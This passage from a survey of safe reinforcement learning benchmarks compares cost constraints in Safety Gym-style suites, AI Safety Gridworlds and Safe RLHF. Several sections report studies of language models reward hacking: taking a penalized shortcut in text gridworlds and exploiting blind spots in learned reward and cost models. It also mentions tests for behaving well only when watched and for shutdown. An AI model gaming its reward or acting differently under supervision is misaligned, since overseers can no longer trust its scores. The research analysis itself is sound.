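$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_b \Big\{\, b + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-b,\,0)\big] \Big\} .$$

The expectation is the average excess over a budget $b$, and UCP keeps this average near zero. If a policy's cost never exceeds 25, its CVaR is at most 25 for any tail fraction.

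All nine suites could score both kinds of constraint, since anyone who runs the tasks can save each episode's total instead of only the average. However, measuring the worst 5% of episodes requires many test episodes. Ji and colleagues used ten evaluations per seed, so the worst 5% is half an episode. Tomilin and colleagues ran 128 for each final policy in CRAX, so the worst 5% is about six episodes.

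A per-step limit, which requires $c_t \le \xi$ at every step, needs a graded cost. Safety Gym's default costs are 0 or 1, so any threshold below 1 forbids every violation and any other threshold permits them all. The constraint formulas in safe-control-gym and the graded costs in CRAX, HASARD and SafeOR-Gym allow limits in between. The survey also covers thresholds that change over time, as when a car enters a road with a different speed limit.

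Wachi and colleagues show that limiting the total cost of every episode is equivalent to requiring that the cost of each step be no more than the remaining budget, which is the quantity Sauté RL shows to its agent. They extend the argument to limits on the average total cost, but it is less useful there because the threshold at each step becomes the policy's own average remaining budget, which a designer can't specify before the policy exists.

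The strictest requirement is no violations at all. Any suite that assigns zero cost to safe steps can measure this by counting episodes without violations, as *SB-TRPO* did, but no number of such episodes can prove that the requirement is met. After 128 in a row, the true share of unsafe episodes could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

The lack of shared software is another obstacle. In the survey's table of algorithms, the four shared libraries (SafePO, OmniSafe, FSRL and OSRL) have methods for only two of the seven formulations, those that limit the average total cost and those that limit the total cost of every episode. For the other five, which include most of the methods that guarantee safety while the agent is still learning, researchers have to find the code released with the original papers, if there is any.

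### A cost that somebody has to write

The developers of a suite write its cost rule, and the suite uses that rule both to train the agent and to grade it, so the grade can't reveal a gap in the rule. On PointGoal1, a robot could knock over the vase in every episode and still get a perfect safety score, because touching the vase adds no cost at that level. In SafeOR-Gym's generator problem, a policy with zero cost can leave customers without power. Both omissions are deliberate, but the scores would be the same if they were accidental.

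Critics say that constraints only move the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues replied that agents can learn costs from people and that prohibitions should carry over between tasks better than goals. They also expect that separating what an agent should do from what it should not do will make learning easier, since algorithms that exploit the structure of a problem tend to need less data.

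Later work supports the claim that agents can learn costs from people. In the work on language models described below, researchers have trained cost models on human judgments of text and reused them in other projects. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) poses a harder version of the problem. The agent receives the layout of a small grid and the rules for moving, but must infer what is dangerous and why from one-bit warnings. The experiments also include text versions of the same dangers in office settings, such as a database migration.

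A person or a program still has to decide when to send the warning. This is easier than writing a cost function because people can often recognize harmful events they could not have defined beforehand, but it works only for harms that somebody notices.

The evidence for transfer between tasks is much weaker. No published comparison for the nine suites applies a cost learned on one task to another. Ray and colleagues' example, the rule against striking a human, is favourable to transfer because it holds for nearly any job. Their Button task is less favourable, because the forbidden buttons keep changing and a cost function learned there has to take the current goal into account. It is an open question how many real prohibitions resemble each case, and a suite could test this by changing the job while keeping the hazards.

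### AI Safety Gridworlds and the hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), published two years before Safety Gym, tests how agents behave when their reward is misspecified. The suite has nine environments on grids of at most ten cells by ten. The agent learns from a reward $R$, but the researchers grade it with a performance function $R^*$ that it never observes. The two functions differ in five environments, called specification problems, and are the same in the other four. Those four test other difficulties, such as a lava lake that has shifted since training.

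In one specification problem, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route earns 45 but pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A detour that leaves the box movable earns 43. The performance function deducts 10 for the cornered box, so the direct route's true score is 35. An agent that maximizes its reward still takes the direct route and scores 8 points less on performance than it would have with the detour.

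Safety Gym would give the agent a cost for cornering the box, and the agent could learn to avoid doing so. In the gridworld, the only signal that separates the two routes is the 2 extra points for taking the wrong one. The agent can choose correctly only if it has a general tendency to avoid actions it can't undo, and the suite exists to encourage research on such tendencies.

The two suites also differ in how they rank idle agents. Ray and colleagues rank a robot that never moves from a safe spot above every robot that breaks the limit. Leike and colleagues combine task performance and safety into one score, so an idle agent can rank below one that finishes the task unsafely.

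Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, which learned to collect the visible reward well but did badly on the hidden score. They expected this, since neither algorithm has a way to guess what the designer left out. They concede that the test may seem unfair, but argue that real designers will also leave things out. To reduce the variation between runs, they discarded the worst quarter of the 20 runs for each agent, which is an odd choice for a safety test.

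The environment closest to Safety Gym is set on an island. The agent receives its distance from the water and has to stay out of it even while learning, so here it does observe the safety constraint.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models from 2025. In one environment, a shortcut crosses a special tile. The visible score deducts 30 points for crossing it only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, while the hidden score deducts them every time. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one.

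That gap is about half of 30, as expected from an agent that takes the shortcut in every episode. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models took it whether or not the supervisor was there. The result is therefore evidence that the models were indifferent to the tile, not that they behaved well only when watched, which is what Leike and colleagues designed the environment to detect.

The prompts also withheld the objective and the reward rules, so some failures may be misunderstandings. In a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, the intended goal, raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of roughly 45. A reasoning version of the same model reached 48 without being told. Misunderstanding can also produce a good score. The reasoning version did very well on a test of whether an agent lets itself be switched off, but only because it mistook the switch-off tile for an item to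 collect and walked onto it.

When Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened. These models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, but the result is to be expected, because training on the visible reward does not teach a model what that reward omits.

### From the simulator to a robot

The published scores in all these suites come from simulation. Ji and colleagues warn that theirs may carry over poorly to complex real applications, and they leave trials on physical robots to future work. Tomilin and colleagues cite the *MuJoCo Playground* project, in which policies trained on the simulator that CRAX uses worked on real robots in some cases. This is encouraging for the simulator, but it doesn't show that a policy that stays within a cost limit in simulation will also do so on hardware.

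*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists ways that use can differ from training, including wrong physical parameters, sensor errors, and motors that don't carry out commands exactly. Constrained policies have little margin for such differences because training pushes them right up to the limit. For example, FOCOPS's cost of 24.6 on level 2 of CRAX's Goal task would exceed the limit if it were 2% higher on a real robot.

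A designer can leave a margin by training with a lower limit. The more systematic approach in robust reinforcement learning is to train for the worst case in a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible physical conditions. Applied to cost, it would require

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{F}} J_c(\pi, P) \le d ,$$

where $P$ stands for one version of the physics, with its own friction, masses and delays. If the set is too small, it may not contain the real robot, and if it is too large, the policy has to guard against conditions that never occur. Among the nine suites, safe-control-gym is the best equipped for this, since it can change a drone's mass or push it with the same simulated wind in every trial. A policy that stays safe across such changes hasn't proved itself on a real drone, but one that fails there isn't ready for a real drone.

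### Safe RLHF: a cost limit for language models

Lagrangian methods have found a use outside robotics. Developers often adapt a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then makes highly scored answers more likely. Josef Dai and colleagues, several of them also on the Safety-Gymnasium team, introduced Safe RLHF in 2023. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately and trained a reward model $r$ on the first set of judgments and a cost model $c$ on the second. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the problem for prompts $x$ and answers $y$ is

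$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d .$$

The training method is PPO-Lagrangian, applied to answers instead of episodes, with an added penalty that keeps the model close to its original version.

The cost itself is quite different from a simulator's. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how the model learns it from pairs of answers. The probability that people judge $y$ more harmful than $y'$ is

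$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c(x,y) - c(x,y'))}} ,$$

so a cost difference of 2 corresponds to 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the predictions unchanged, and the comparisons alone therefore can't give a limit any meaning. Dai and colleagues also used labels that mark single answers as safe or unsafe, which ties zero to the boundary between them.

Costs can then be negative, so the multiplier can fall even when the limit is zero. This avoids the problem in *SB-TRPO*, where the baselines did badly because their multipliers could only rise. But negative costs also let very harmless answers offset harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which is within a limit of zero. In the robot suites, an episode's cost cannot fall below zero, so safe episodes cannot cancel out the cost of unsafe ones.

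The 2025 and 2026 successors each address a weakness that the robot benchmarks had already exposed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and replaces the plain average with a constraint that must hold with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a 2026 method called RAD instead constrains the whole distribution of costs.

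Oscillation is the concern of *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). Many convergence guarantees don't cover the final policy, but the model that a company releases is the last one it trained. The proposed remedy is an "optimistic" update of both the model and the multiplier. In the standard form of this technique, with $g_k$ for the excess cost at update $k$, the multiplier changes by

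$$\eta\,\big(g_k + (g_k - g_{k-1})\big) .$$

Over many updates, the extra bracket sums to a term proportional to the latest excess. Stooke and colleagues added this same term in 2020 to damp the multiplier on Safety Gym.

Safe RLHF has to train three models. Two other successors, primal-dual DPO and SafeDPO, reduce that work by learning more directly from the comparisons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* drops the adjustable multiplier and returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

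A suite such as Safety-Gymnasium can be useful to this work for testing the update rule with little compute. If a new multiplier overshoots badly with a simulated robot, there is good reason to check for the same fault before using much more compute on a language model. A ranking of algorithms is less likely to carry over, since changing a single PPO setting altered the ranking on CRAX's Push task.

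The scores can't show whether a language model's answers are harmless, because that depends on the cost model. If the cost model rates a harmful answer as harmless, the answer earns its full reward, so a language model trained under a cost limit has an incentive to find such answers. Çağatan and Zhao note that models already exploit the errors of learned reward models in this way. A robot in a simulator can't lower its measured cost by finding a hazard that the simulator fails to register, unless the code has a bug.

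Tests of how well an algorithm optimizes can miss flaws in the cost model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries a new constrained algorithm on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, using the reward and cost models that PKU-Alignment released. It tracks convergence by scoring a separate batch of answers with the same two models, so the curve will converge just as smoothly if the cost model misses some kind of harm.
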